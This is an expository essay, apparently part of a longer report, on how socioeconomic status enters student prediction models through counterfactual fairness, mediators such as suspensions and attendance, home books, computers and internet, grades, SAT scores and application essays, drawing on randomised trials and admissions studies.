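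This standard may suit admissions. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of girls whose entrance exam scores suffer from barriers earlier in their education, an effect the standard would correct for. The standard is a poor fit for an early-warning system. In the attendance example, the average prediction is 59 for both groups, although poorer students actually average 56 and richer students 62. Kusner and colleagues show that, under conditions which hold here, a counterfactually fair model also satisfies demographic parity, so the system would flag too few of the poorer students who need help.

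Kusner and colleagues also describe a weaker version that allows paths judged to be fair. They apply it to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate because they tended to apply to more competitive courses. They argue that the university could use an applicant's choice of course if that choice was under the applicant's control. The weaker version would also allow a school to use attendance, but the argument from choice is less convincing for a child who stays at home to look after her brothers.

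The simplest way to meet the full standard is to use only features that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence, even indirectly, which Kusner and colleagues call Level 1. At Level 2, the model infers a hidden factor that the attribute doesn't influence, such as a student's knowledge. At Level 3, it uses what remains of each feature after subtracting the attribute's estimated effect, such as the extra days of absence. Kusner and colleagues ran a test on 21,790 American law students, with race and sex as the sensitive attributes. They believed that both affected entrance scores and earlier grades, so Level 1 left them with no features. Compared with a model that used everything, the typical error in predicting first-year grades was 2% higher when they dropped only race and sex, 5% higher at Level 3 and 6% higher at Level 2.

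### Counterfactual fairness in school data

In 2025, Kim and Kim applied Level 1 to the Portuguese school data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used an algorithm to estimate the causal diagram from the data, then removed gender and every feature downstream of it in the diagram. In the mathematics file, this removed study time, absences, free time, going out, alcohol consumption, paid lessons, family support and both earlier grades.

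Predictions for boys and girls became much more alike than those from a model that only left out gender. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's predictions would have to shift to match the other's, fell from 0.74 to 0.12 in mathematics and from 0.63 to 0.10 in Portuguese. But the typical error of a linear model rose from 2.0 to 4.2 marks out of 20 in mathematics, and from 1.2 to 2.8 in Portuguese. With the two subjects combined and the simple guess from Cohausz and colleagues' comparison as the baseline, the share of variation the model explained fell from about 84% to about 22%.

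This loss probably comes mainly from removing the two earlier grades, which Level 1 excludes even if gender affects them only slightly. Kim and Kim suggest that it occurs because performance depends strongly on gender, but that seems unlikely, since removing gender alone left the error almost unchanged.

In the Open University data, where the sensitive attribute was disability, the method removed only disability and the student's highest qualification. The gap between groups hardly changed (0.034 in both cases), and the model became somewhat worse at ranking students.

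Level 1 would be even harder to use for SES. Family background plausibly influences every study feature in the Portuguese data, so Level 1 would leave little to predict with. Levels 2 and 3 would keep more information, but they require stronger assumptions about the causal diagram.

The causal diagrams Kim and Kim estimated are doubtful. The diagram for the mathematics file shows gender directly affecting how often students go out, but the one for the Portuguese file doesn't. Kim and Kim conclude that each subject needs its own causal model, but whether gender affects teenagers' social lives is unlikely to depend on which subject's grades a file contains. The algorithm also assumes continuous variables and linear effects, whereas many of the features are yes-or-no answers.

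### Two diagrams for the same data

Even a perfect algorithm with unlimited data couldn't always recover the right diagram. Suppose a school has these records for 200 students:

| | Often absent | Of these, fail | Rarely absent | Of these, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students on free meals | 40 | 20 | 60 | 6 |
| 100 other students | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 |

In both groups, 50% of students who are often absent fail, compared with 10% of the rest. One explanation is that poverty causes absence and absence causes failure. If so, absence is a mediator, and a programme that got all 60 absent students to attend regularly would reduce failures among them from 30 to 6.

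Another explanation is that 40 of the families on free meals and 20 of the others are in serious hardship, such as heavy debt, which the school doesn't record. Hardship keeps these children out of school and separately makes half of them fail, perhaps because they sleep badly. The missed lessons do no harm. This explanation produces the same table, but absence is now a proxy for a part of SES that free meal records miss, and the attendance programme would prevent no failures.

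Comparing students with the same free-meal status can't separate the explanations, because absent students fail five times as often in both groups. Most schools measure SES crudely, so unrecorded hardship could nearly always produce such a pattern. The school could learn more by offering the attendance programme to a random half of the absent students and comparing the two halves' results.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove a more general result. Even if the modeller has already decided which variables are resolving, no test based only on the joint distribution of a sensitive attribute such as SES, the features, the label and the prediction can always determine whether the prediction depends on the attribute through an unacceptable path. Their proof constructs two causal diagrams that produce identical data. The attribute affects the outcome only through a resolving variable in one diagram and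 directly in the other, yet the best possible model makes the same predictions in both. Numerical tests for proxies therefore need causal assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm.

### Can a feature be part of SES and also an effect of it?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to drawing causal diagrams for social categories at all. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that someone could change one causal link without changing the others. But they argue that many supposed effects of a category are part of what the category is.

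Their first example is religion. A diagram might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", and a statistician might try to estimate the effect of being Catholic with attendance at Mass held constant. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to Saturday services at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Attending Mass partly constitutes the category, much as hydrogen atoms partly constitute a water molecule.

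They make the same argument about sex. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, they say, is that more men apply to study mathematics and that people associate the subject with men. Without any such patterns, sex would be like having attached earlobes, which has no social meaning. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but earlobes have no social meaning, so it wouldn't be discrimination in the usual sense. They therefore see little point in asking how a university would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics.

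When the inputs are indicators, this objection is stronger for SES than for sex. People can dispute whether applying to study mathematics is part of being a man, but PISA's index includes parents' education by definition. It makes no sense to ask how that index affects grades when education, occupation and possessions are all held constant, because nothing in the index is left to vary. The explanatory approach has the same problem. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, say that job candidates' education could explain why an employer hires more men than women. If the sensitive attribute were the candidates' SES, their education would be part of that attribute and couldn't justify a difference in hiring by SES.

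SES is easier to separate into components than sex. Kusner and colleagues defend treating race and sex as causes by saying that "changing" them is shorthand for many more specific changes, such as changing the name on a job application. This defence works better for SES because many of the specific changes are possible in practice. For example, a government can give a family money without changing the mother's qualifications. A diagram can therefore replace the single SES variable with income, education and occupation, each with its own arrows. An auditor who asks what a model would have predicted for a student from a "richer family" then has to specify which of these to change, and may get a different answer for each.

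Splitting SES into components doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument. The effect of low income on a child depends on what families have to pay for. If school buses, meals and doctors were free, poor children would probably miss less school, and being poor would also be a somewhat different social position. But attendance isn't part of SES in the way that parental education is. If a city ran free buses and every poor child began attending regularly, their families would still have low incomes and low-status jobs.

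A school can treat attendance as an effect of SES and argue about whether that effect is acceptable. It can't do the same for an indicator such as home internet access, because a model that uses an indicator is using part of SES, even if internet access also helps with homework. The school has to defend that use directly.

### When a mediator passes on unfair treatment

A mediator isn't necessarily a legitimate input, because SES may affect it through someone's unfair decision. School suspensions are an example. *Disparities in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (Barrett, McEachin and colleagues, 2019) found that when poor and non-poor students fought each other, the poor students tended to receive slightly longer suspensions. Brookings' *Discipline disparities and discrimination in schools* also reports longer suspensions for low-income students for the same types of infraction.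 The comparison of fights is better evidence, because both students took part in the same incident, whereas two infractions of the same type can differ in seriousness. It could still mislead if poor students started the fights more often.

Suppose two students are equally to blame for a fight, but their school suspends the poorer one for 4 days and the richer one for 3. If each day out of school raises the risk of dropping out by 2 percentage points, an accurate model will predict a risk 2 points higher for the poorer student. Suspension is a true mediator here, since the missed lessons do harm. But the whole difference comes from the unequal punishment, and if the school then uses the prediction to refuse her a place in an advanced class, it penalises her a second time.

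Attendance records can have the same problem. PACE (2023) found that California schools labelled about 38% of absences unexcused in the three years it studied, and that disadvantaged students' absences were much more likely to get this label. Education Week's *Some Students Are Less Likely to Have Absences Excused* (2023) notes that the analysis couldn't determine whether schools labelled absences differently when the cause was the same. Poorer families might also find it harder to get a doctor's note. Until someone settles this, total absences are a safer feature than unexcused absences, though they don't distinguish truancy from illness.

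Baker and colleagues would keep disciplinary incidents in dropout models, even though they accept that some administrators punish Black students more often than White students for the same behaviour. The incidents usually reflect some real behaviour, and schools can reduce them. Seeing that suspensions raise the risk of dropout might also discourage an administrator from suspending a student unfairly. This is a reasonable defence when the model is meant to get students help, but it doesn't justify using suspensions to decide who gets into an advanced class.

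The formal standards deal with unfair punishment in different ways. The explanatory approach assumes there is none, since it requires that no discrimination is hidden in the explanatory feature. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' approach, someone has to notice the unfairness and refuse to treat suspensions as a resolving variable. Counterfactual fairness removes the effect of SES on suspensions without anyone having to prove unfairness, but it also removes any difference that reflects how students behaved. A school could instead replace the number of days suspended with the number and type of incidents, which are closer to the students' conduct. That would remove bias in the length of punishments, but not bias in which incidents teachers report.

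## Books, internet access and devices as predictors

Researchers disagree about whether books and computers at home are ordinary inputs or personal characteristics to check a model against. In *Fairness of In-session Dropout Prediction* (2022), Rzepka, Simbeck and colleagues took the second view when they audited a German spelling platform's model, which predicts after each sentence of an exercise whether the student will quit before finishing. They kept the number of books at home out of the model and used it only to compare errors between students with fewer than 10 books, whom they called the protected group, and students with more than 100. They treated books as a sign of the home literacy environment, roughly how much reading goes on in a family. *FAIREDU* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024) also lists the home literacy environment as a sensitive feature, along with parents' education and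 income.

The spelling model worked better for students with few books. False alarms, in which it wrongly predicted that a student would quit, were 7 to 21 percentage points less common for them than for students with many books, depending on the algorithm and the stage of the exercise. But late in long exercises, false alarms were 11 to 13 points more common for students whose parents had no high school diploma. An audit by books would therefore have found a different group badly served than an audit by parental education. Neither result is very secure, because only 2,749 people answered the voluntary survey about their families, while the platform data covered 52,032 users.

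### Home resources as ordinary inputs

Tertulino and Alencar (2025), in *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance*, used home resources as direct inputs to models that predicted whether a student would score above average. Their data were 6.5 million records from the 2023 round of SAEB, Brazil's national school test, and the variables included parents' education, the number of bedrooms, home internet access and whether the home had a computer. Having a computer at home raised a student's predicted chance of scoring above average.

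The strongest predictor was the school's average socioeconomic level. Brazil's testing agency calculates it from students' answers about their parents' education and about possessions such as books, internet access and computers. Home resources therefore entered the model twice, once for the individual student and once in the school average. Tertulino and Alencar describe a home computer as a proxy for the family's circumstances, but don't treat that as a reason to leave it out.

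Tertulino and Alencar's best model, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many deep decision trees), was 90.2% accurate. That figure is probably too high, since three other algorithms reached only 62–64% with the same features. Always guessing "below average" would have been right 51% of the time. Tertulino and Alencar attribute the difference between the models mainly to running the other three with default settings.

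Duplicate records seem a more likely cause. The study matched students to teachers by school and class, so a class with several teachers would produce several copies of each student. The data contain 4.6 million ninth-grade records, which is more than the number of ninth-graders in Brazil. If copies of the same student were in both the training and test data, a random forest could have memorised many of the test records. The 62–64% is a safer guide to what the features can predict, and the feature ranking also deserves some caution because it comes from the random forest.

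In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) also used home resources as inputs, with PISA data from 459,842 students in 65 countries. They trained a model on American students to identify the top tenth in science. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for top students and for everyone else, was 71.6% in the United States and 50% in Indonesia, which is no better than chance. Models trained on each country's own data did about as well in poor countries as in rich ones, but different features mattered in the less developed countries.

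With other factors held constant, books, one of those features, predicted achievement less strongly in less developed countries, which matches what Eriksson and colleagues found. Access to computers for running scientific simulations predicted it more strongly there. A vendor that trains a model in one country and sells it in another would carry over the wrong weights for both features.

These studies disagree partly because they had different aims. The German platform was meant for intervening with individual students, while the other two studies looked for factors that matter across whole school systems. None of the studies shows whether a book or a computer changes a child's results. Li and colleagues say that their models are correlational and that establishing causes would take randomised trials, which other researchers have run for all three features.

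### Books

*Family scholarly culture and educational success* (Evans, Kelley and colleagues, 2010) pooled surveys of more than 70,000 adults in 27 countries. The surveys asked roughly how many books the respondent's family had when the respondent was about 14. On average, people from homes without books had completed about 7 years of education, compared with about 14 years for people from homes with 500 or more.

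Part of this gap exists because educated parents own more books. The difference between a bookless home and one with 500 books fell to 3.2 years (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 3.3) after controlling for parents' education, father's occupation, the country's wealth and other factors. That is as large as the difference between children whose parents had 15 years of schooling and those whose parents had 3, and twice the difference between a professional's child and a farm labourer's child.

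Evans and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of books, so each doubling counts the same. An increase from 10 books to 20 is associated with about a third of a year more schooling, and so is an increase from 250 to 500. The difference in schooling associated with books was larger when parents had little education. It was 4.3 years for children of parents with little or no schooling, and 2.8 years for children whose parents had left after eighth or ninth grade.

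The narrow confidence interval reflects the size of the sample and doesn't account for factors the analysis left out, such as family income or how well the parents could read. Evans and colleagues treat a home library as a sign of "scholarly culture", a way of life in which people read books, enjoy them and talk about them. They don't think the books alone explain the whole association. In Australia, where they also had data on reading, only 2% of parents with at least 100 books never read.

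They add that books are cheap, so owning many of them reflects a family's preferences more than its wealth. If so, PISA shouldn't include books in a scale that stands in for wealth. A model that uses books would still be using family background, but a different aspect of it than a model that uses cars.

The pattern is similar for much younger children. *Association between availability of children's book and the literacy-numeracy skills of children* analyses UNICEF surveys of three- and four-year-olds in 35 low- and middle-income countries. Children with at least one children's book at home were 2.97 times as likely to be on track in literacy and numeracy as children with none. Adjusting for the mother's education, household wealth, the child's age and the area reduced the ratio to 1.89 (1.75 to 2.03).

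Controls removed just over half of the excess in both studies (from 7 years to 3.2, and from 1.97 to 0.89 above a ratio of 1). Since fairly crude controls removed that much, better ones would probably remove more, and the UNICEF analysis warns of remaining confounding. The UNICEF ratio was highest in the poorest countries, whereas in PISA books predict least there. These findings are compatible because owning one picture book at the age of four differs from living with full bookshelves at 15, and ratios can easily be large where few children are on track.

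### Trials that gave children books

In a trial, researchers choose at random which children get the books, so the families in the two groups are similar on average. The longest-running evidence comes from high-poverty schools in the United States.

In Florida, 1,713 first- and second-graders in 17 schools took part in a trial of book fairs that supplied summer reading for three years. The books raised reading achievement by 35–40% of a grade level three years after the trial began, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Evidence Summary for Annual Book Fairs in High-Poverty Elementary Schools* (2017). All the schools were in two districts, so the trial was worth repeating elsewhere. Arnold Ventures' *Replication Randomized Controlled Trial of Annual Book Fairs to Promote Summer Reading* reports that a replication in rural Tennessee found positive but not statistically significant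 effects after two years.

A larger trial in Milwaukee supports the Florida result. Geoffrey Borman and his colleagues randomly assigned 60 high-poverty schools either to receive free books or to wait until the study was over. Children in the first group got an average of seven books a year, or 34 over five years. *Findings From A Randomized Controlled Trial, And The Impact We're Making*, published by Bernie's Book Bank, the charity that supplied the books, reports statistically significant reading gains. Borman published the results in a scientific journal in April 2026, according to ASU News' *Book reading over summer months proven to boost educational gains in kids* (2026).

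*Do Book Giveaway Programs Promote the Home Literacy Environment* (de Bondt, Willenberg and Bus, 2020) combined 44 studies of three programmes that give books to families with babies and toddlers. The programmes improved children's literacy-related skills by 0.25 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.31), enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Correcting for small studies that probably went unpublished reduced this to 0.22. Only 14 of the 44 studies assigned families or groups at random. The randomised studies found smaller effects on reading at home than the others (0.22 against 0.38), but random assignment made no significant difference to the effects found on children's skills.

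The book-gift programmes had no clear effect on the number of children's books in the home. The estimate was 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval that just reached zero, and 0.09 after correction. The gifts seem to have worked mostly by getting parents to read with their children. Reach Out and Read gives a family at most about 10 books, through a doctor or nurse who explains why reading matters, and its effect on children's interest and skills was 0.42. Imagination Library posts up to 60 books with no personal contact, and its effect was 0.25. This comparison gives little support to the idea that the number of books is what matters, though it isn't randomised, and the Reach Out and Read studies more often measured children's interest in books, which responds more readily than their skills.

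In a prediction model, the number of books at home is partly a legitimate input and partly a proxy for socioeconomic status. Some of its weight probably reflects a real effect, because children who get books and use them read better. But the usual survey measure is a count of books on shelves, which is often inaccurate, and giving 500 books to a home with none would leave most of the differences between it and a 500-book home.

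If the association in Evans and colleagues' survey figures were causal, adding 34 children's books to a home with 10 books, a little more than two doublings, would add about 0.7 years of schooling. That would be a remarkably large effect for so few books, but the trials can't test it directly because they measured reading, not years of schooling.

### Computers

Having a computer at home also predicts high school graduation. In *Home Computers and Educational Outcomes*, Beltran, Das and Fairlie (2010) analysed two American surveys and found that teenagers with a home computer were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to graduate, after controlling for individual, parental and family characteristics.

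Fairlie then tested the relationship in an experiment with Jonathan Robinson, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* (2013). They recruited 1,123 students without a home computer, in grades 6 to 10 at 15 California schools, and gave a randomly chosen half a free computer to keep. These students used computers about two and a half hours a week more than the control group, for schoolwork but also for games and social networking. At the end of the school year, Fairlie and Robinson found no effect on grades, test scores, credits earned, attendance or discipline. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects in either direction.

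The Romanian government gave poor families vouchers worth €200 towards a computer, starting with the lowest incomes and stopping when the money ran out. Families with incomes just below the cut-off were almost the same as families just above it, except that they got a voucher. In *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (2011), Malamud and Pop-Eleches compared the two groups in a survey of more than 3,000 families. Children in the voucher families had school grades roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics, English and Romanian. They did better on a test of computer skills, and there was some evidence that they did better on a test of abstract reasoning.

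A model trained on ordinary Romanian school records would probably have predicted higher grades for children with computers, since richer families own more computers. But among poor families, getting a computer lowered children's grades. A feature's weight can therefore mislead a school about whether providing that resource would help or harm a child, as well as about the size of the effect.

The largest experiments were in Peru. In one, about 1,000 primary school children in Lima, chosen by lottery, received a laptop to use at home. *One Laptop per Child at Home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) found no effect on achievement or cognitive skills a few months later, and teachers reported that the winners made less effort at school. The other experiment placed laptops in rural primary schools. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues) reports the latest results,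 based on ten years of administrative records for 531 schools and their students. The programme had no significant effect on academic performance, primary or secondary school completion, or university enrolment, and there was some evidence that it slowed students' progress from grade to grade. Students did become better at using computers.

The rural programme is weaker evidence about home computers than the Lima lottery, because many schools kept the laptops on the premises and teachers made little use of them in class. But ten years is long enough to answer the common objection that the shorter trials ended before a computer's benefits could appear.

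### Home internet

Home internet has a smaller association with results in the Portuguese school data, the dataset researchers use most. In its mathematics file, the final grades of the 329 students with internet at home averaged about 1.2 marks out of 20 higher than those of the 66 without it. Because the second group is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0 to 2.4 marks. Internet access accounts for about 1% of the variation in final grades.

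In *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?*, Malamud, Cueto and colleagues (2019) compared three groups of children in Peru: those who won a laptop with high-speed internet, those who won only a laptop, and those who won neither. Internet access made children better at using the internet, but it had no significant effect on mathematics, reading, cognitive skills or school grades relative to either of the other groups.

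Until recently, broadband speed in England depended on the distance to the local telephone exchange, so neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary between exchange areas could have very different speeds. Faber, Sanchis-Guarner and Weinhardt (2015), in *ICT and Education*, compared such neighbours and concluded that even large differences in speed had no effect on attainment.

A later paper, *Home Broadband and Human Capital Formation* (Sanchis-Guarner, Montalbán and Weinhardt, 2021), used a similar design but reached a different answer. It estimated that an extra megabit per second raised the test scores of 14-year-olds by 1.37 percentile ranks between 2005 and 2008, or about 5% of a standard deviation. Two of its three authors had also worked on the earlier paper, so the answer is probably sensitive to the students, years and methods chosen. Both papers measure speed, which may matter less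 than having a connection at all. An extra megabit was a big improvement at the low speeds of those years, so the estimate can't be applied to homes with modern broadband.

### What a null effect implies for a model

A trial that finds no effect doesn't make a feature useless for forecasting. The difference in results between students with and without a device has two parts:

observed gap = effect of having the device + other differences between the families.

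An algorithm that only has to predict accurately uses the whole gap in marks between students who have a resource, such as home internet, and those who don't. A trial measures how much of that gap the resource itself causes, and the rest comes from other differences between the students. Suppose students with home internet score 1.2 marks higher, and a trial in the same population finds an effect of zero with a confidence interval of −0.3 to 0.3. The other differences then account for between 0.9 and 1.5 marks, at least three quarters of the gap. Home internet may still predict marks just as well, but most of its weight reflects the family.

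Home internet can help predict grades without affecting them, and a school that forgets this can make mistakes. Suppose its model adds 1 mark for home internet, and the school pays to connect 50 students who had none. At the next update, the predictions for all 50 rise by a mark. If the connection has no effect on grades, those predictions are now too high, and students who were just below the threshold for extra tutoring will lose it. Anyone who judged the scheme by predicted grades would also wrongly conclude that it had worked.

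The null results have limits. All the trials gave devices to children who lacked them, who were mostly poor, so they don't measure how a computer affects a richer child with a parent who can supervise. An average effect of zero can also combine gains for some children with losses for others, as the mixed results in Romania suggest. More importantly, several of the trials took place when schools rarely required students to work online. When students can reach lessons only through an internet connection, as was the case for many in 2020, lacking one clearly harms them. A model trained before a school moved its homework online could underestimate the importance of access, even if its weight for internet access had until then mostly reflected family background.

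### Students who leave fewer traces

Access matters more directly when a model measures effort by students' activity on a learning platform. Many of these models count logins, clicks or hours online. A student without home internet can download a reading at school and study it at home, but the platform will record only one click.

Suppose every student's final mark is 40 plus 2 for each hour of study a week. Students with home internet do all their studying on the platform, while those without it do a quarter of their studying on the platform, in the school library, and the rest from printed pages.

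| | Real hours a week | Hours on the platform | Final mark | Prediction from platform hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, home internet | 8 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Ben, no home internet | 12 | 3 | 64 | 46 |

If nearly all past students had home internet, the model learns to predict a student's mark as 40 + 2 × platform hours. This prediction is correct for Ana but 18 marks too low for Ben. A counsellor who looked up the reason for Ben's prediction would find "low engagement", even though he works harder than Ana.

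Adding home internet as a feature helps, but how much depends on the kind of model. If students without internet study 10 hours a week on average, they average 2.5 hours on the platform and a score of 60. A model that gives them a fixed adjustment will add 15 marks, since 40 + 15 + 2 × 2.5 = 60. Ben's prediction rises to 61, still 3 marks too low. To predict his score exactly, the model has to count each of his recorded hours as four, which decision trees can approximate if the data include enough students like him.

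In this example, including a disadvantage as an input raises the disadvantaged student's prediction. The argument is similar to the one about paid coaching, where the same test score meant different things for different applicants. The example also complicates the usual reading of a feature's weight. Suppose that students without internet also score 6 marks lower for the same hours of study, for other reasons connected with poverty. The adjustment then shrinks from 15 marks to 9. A 9-mark bonus for having no internet might puzzle an auditor. If two large effects cancelled out and left an adjustment near zero, an auditor might wrongly conclude that access didn't matter.

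Common ways of sorting features can hide how home internet access distorts platform activity as a measure of effort. Cohausz and colleagues, for example, counted platform activity as a study feature and home internet as a background feature. A school that follows their advice to drop background features will keep the distorted measure and lose the information that could correct it.

The label can also be distorted. On the German spelling platform, a student counts as dropping out of a session if she leaves before completing the exercises. A student whose connection fails, or whose brother needs the laptop, produces the same record as one who gives up. The data come from March and April 2020, when schools had closed and many families were sharing devices. Rzepka and colleagues had no data on connections, so their audit couldn't separate these cases. Adding home internet access to a model trained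 on such a label would improve its predictions of who leaves a session, but for some students it would be predicting an interruption rather than a loss of motivation.

A school can deal with this without putting home internet in the model. It can use measures that depend less on a connection, such as assignments handed in and answers to quizzes taken in class. It can use a platform that stores activity offline and uploads it later. Or it can ask students about their access and show the answer to the counsellor next to the engagement score. This last option keeps the family's circumstances out of the calculation, but the score will still be too low. A false alarm could even help a student like Ben if it leads someone to discover that he has no connection. It does harm if the school responds with a talk about motivation or uses the score to decide who gets into an advanced class.

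### How the three features compare

All three features are indicators, because PISA uses them to measure SES. They differ in what else they are.

| Feature | Association with attainment | Causal evidence | Can a school change it? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books at home | 3.2 more years of schooling with 500 books than with none, after controls | Most trials of free books find modest gains in reading; how families use the books seems to matter more than the number | It can give books, but has less influence over how much a family reads | Indicator, and partly a mediator |
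| Home computer | American teenagers with one are 6–8 points more likely to finish high school, after controls | No effect on grades or test scores in California or Peru; lower grades in Romania | Yes, by lending or giving laptops | Indicator that works mainly as a proxy |
| Home internet | About 1.2 marks out of 20 in the Portuguese mathematics file, without controls | No effect on achievement in Peru; conflicting results on broadband speed in England | Often, by paying for a connection where there is coverage | Indicator that works mainly as a proxy, but a mediator where schoolwork is online |

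## Grades, test scores, essays and schools as carriers of family background

Grades, test scores and essays all vary with family background, as do the past results of a student's school, which some models also use. The first three look like better inputs than home resources because they depend on the student's own work rather than on what parents can buy, such as a laptop. Of the four, grades are the easiest to defend as an input and the school's past results are the hardest.

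### High school grades

The University of California (2020) found that parental income, parental education and ethnicity together accounted for 11% of the variation in its applicants' high school grades in 2016, up from 5% in the late 1990s. They accounted for 43% of the variation in scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main American admission tests, up from 26%. These figures include ethnicity, so the shares for SES alone are probably smaller.

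Grades follow family background less closely than test scores do, partly because each school marks its own students. If a rich school and a poor school both give a quarter of their students As, the grades hide any difference in what the two schools' students have learned. *The Role of Admissions Test Scores, Socioeconomic Status, and High School Grades* (Zwick, 2012) describes a study of nearly 100,000 students that separated differences within schools from differences between them. Among White students, who fitted the pattern best, family income correlated at 0.24 with SAT mathematics scores and 0.10 with grades when all schools were pooled. Within schools, the average correlations were 0.15 and 0.10.

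Zwick considers the within-school figures more important because they describe individual students. But a university compares applicants from different schools, so the pooled figures are a better guide to whom it would admit. Those figures imply that a university would admit more poor students if it ranked applicants by grades rather than test scores.

The disadvantage of grades is that an A may reflect less learning at one school than at another. Zwick and a colleague predicted the first-year college grades of about 71,000 students from their high school grades alone. On a four-point scale, the predictions were a quarter of a point too high for Black students and a fifth of a point too high for Latino students, most of whom had attended low-SES high schools. Adding SAT scores reduced the errors to 0.12 and 0.09 points. Zwick thinks poorer schools tend to teach less well and grade more generously.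 The economist Jesse Rothstein doubts that this matters much. He reports that in his University of California data, grades predicted college success as well across high schools as within them (*Comments on the Standardized Testing Task Force Report's Treatment of Predictive Validity*, 2020).

### The dispute over the SAT

SAT scores rise steadily with family income. In 2011, test-takers with family incomes above $200,000 averaged 586 in mathematics and those with incomes up to $20,000 averaged 460, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Much of this gap is probably a real difference in what students have learned, although critics often blame coaching or questions that suit wealthier students. Zwick points out that gaps of 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations between students who qualify for subsidised lunches and those who don't also appear in a national survey of achievement. That survey follows the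 school curriculum and produces no individual scores, so nobody has a reason to coach for it.

The SAT might predict college grades because it measures academic skills, or because it reflects a family background that itself helps students in college. Rothstein (2004), in *College performance predictions and the SAT*, concluded that much of the test's predictive power at the University of California came from its correlation with the demographic make-up of students' high schools. The part of the score that this make-up didn't predict was notably less useful for forecasting first-year grades. Correcting for how the university selected its students, which the usual methods ignore, also reduced his estimate of the test's contribution by about 20%.

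Sackett, Kuncel and colleagues (2009), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Relationship between the SAT® and Freshman GPA*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on 41 colleges. SAT scores correlated at 0.47 with first-year grades, and at 0.44 after they controlled for SES. The drop is small because SES predicts first-year grades only weakly. SES correlated at 0.42 with SAT scores, and the three published figures together imply a correlation of only about 0.19 between SES and first-year grades. SES therefore accounts for roughly 0.42 × 0.19, or 0.08, of the 0.47 correlation between SAT scores and grades.

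One objection was that this analysis left out high school grades. *The Role of Socioeconomic Status in SAT-Grade Relationships* (Sackett, Kuncel and colleagues, 2012) included them, using data on 143,606 students at 110 colleges. The SAT still improved predictions, and controlling for SES made little difference. The College Board, which runs the SAT, funded the 2012 paper, and Sackett advises the organisation. These ties are a reason to want independent confirmation, but they don't explain the disagreement.

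The choice of university can't fully explain the difference in findings, because the 2012 paper also found little effect of SES in data from the University of California. The choice of controls probably explains more of it. Rothstein controlled for characteristics of the student's high school, whereas Sackett and colleagues controlled for the student's own SES. A school's make-up also reflects its teaching, its neighbourhood and the student's classmates. Controlling for it therefore removes more of the advantages that some students have, but it may also remove real differences in how much mathematics they know.

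The more recent *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,620 students who entered some of the most selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023. Among students with the same high school grades, an extra 100 SAT points predicted a first-year grade average 0.166 points higher on a four-point scale. The figure fell by 37%, to 0.105, with controls that included family income, first-generation status, race, the disadvantages of the student's high school, recruitment as an athlete and whether a parent had attended the same college. Some of these controls aren't measures of SES, so the whole drop can't be attributed to SES alone.

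| Study | Students | Main background controls | Effect on the test's predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothstein | University of California, 1993 admissions | High school demographics | Notably lower |
| Sackett and colleagues | 41 colleges | The student's SES | Correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.44 |
| University of California | Its own students, 2015 entry | Student demographics | Falls from better than high school grades to equal, for first-year grades |
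| Friedman and colleagues | 14,620 students at highly selective colleges | Family, race, school and type of application | Weight falls by 37% |

These results conflict less than the conclusions people draw from them. In every study, test scores keep some predictive power after the controls. They lose a little when the control is family SES and more when the controls also cover the school or race.

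Rothstein's objection is partly moral. No university would openly give applicants extra points for having rich parents, even if this made its predictions more accurate. He argues that the SAT can "launder" information about family background, because when a model omits SES, part of the effect of background shows up as an effect of the test. The objection applies to any feature that correlates with SES, but it matters more for test scores than for grades. He found that grades were about as predictive within demographic groups as across them.

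The case for the SAT also depends on which students are compared. At the colleges in Friedman and colleagues' study, high school grades predicted little once test scores and the other controls were included. A student with a 3.2 average did less than 0.1 points worse in college than one with a 4.0. Friedman and colleagues suggest that so many strong applicants now have near-perfect grades that grades no longer separate them. But they also cite research on Chicago's public schools in which high school grades predicted college graduation much better than ACT scores did. At the University of California, too, high school grades were the better predictor of four-year graduation after controlling for demographics.

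Friedman and colleagues then asked whether the test understates what disadvantaged students can do. If coaching inflated richer students' scores, poorer students should get better college grades than richer students with the same score. But the college grades of students from disadvantaged high schools averaged 0.03 points lower than those of others with the same score, well within the margin of error. This is good evidence against a large coaching effect at these colleges, but another effect could cancel it out. A poorer student whose score understates her ability may also have to work during term, which would lower her college grades. The sample also included few very poor students, since even its bottom income group extended to $91,800 a year.

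### Application essays

Some universities have responded to this dispute by giving test scores less weight, which gives more weight to the rest of the application, including essays. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) analyzed about 240,000 essays by 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. An algorithm sorted the words into 70 topics based on which words tended to occur together. A separate program measured 89 features of style, such as the use of commas and long words.

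Essay topics accounted for 16% of the variation in household income and style features for 13%, compared with 12% for SAT scores. Richer applicants wrote more often about seeking answers to scientific or philosophical questions, while poorer applicants wrote more often about tutoring groups or managing time.

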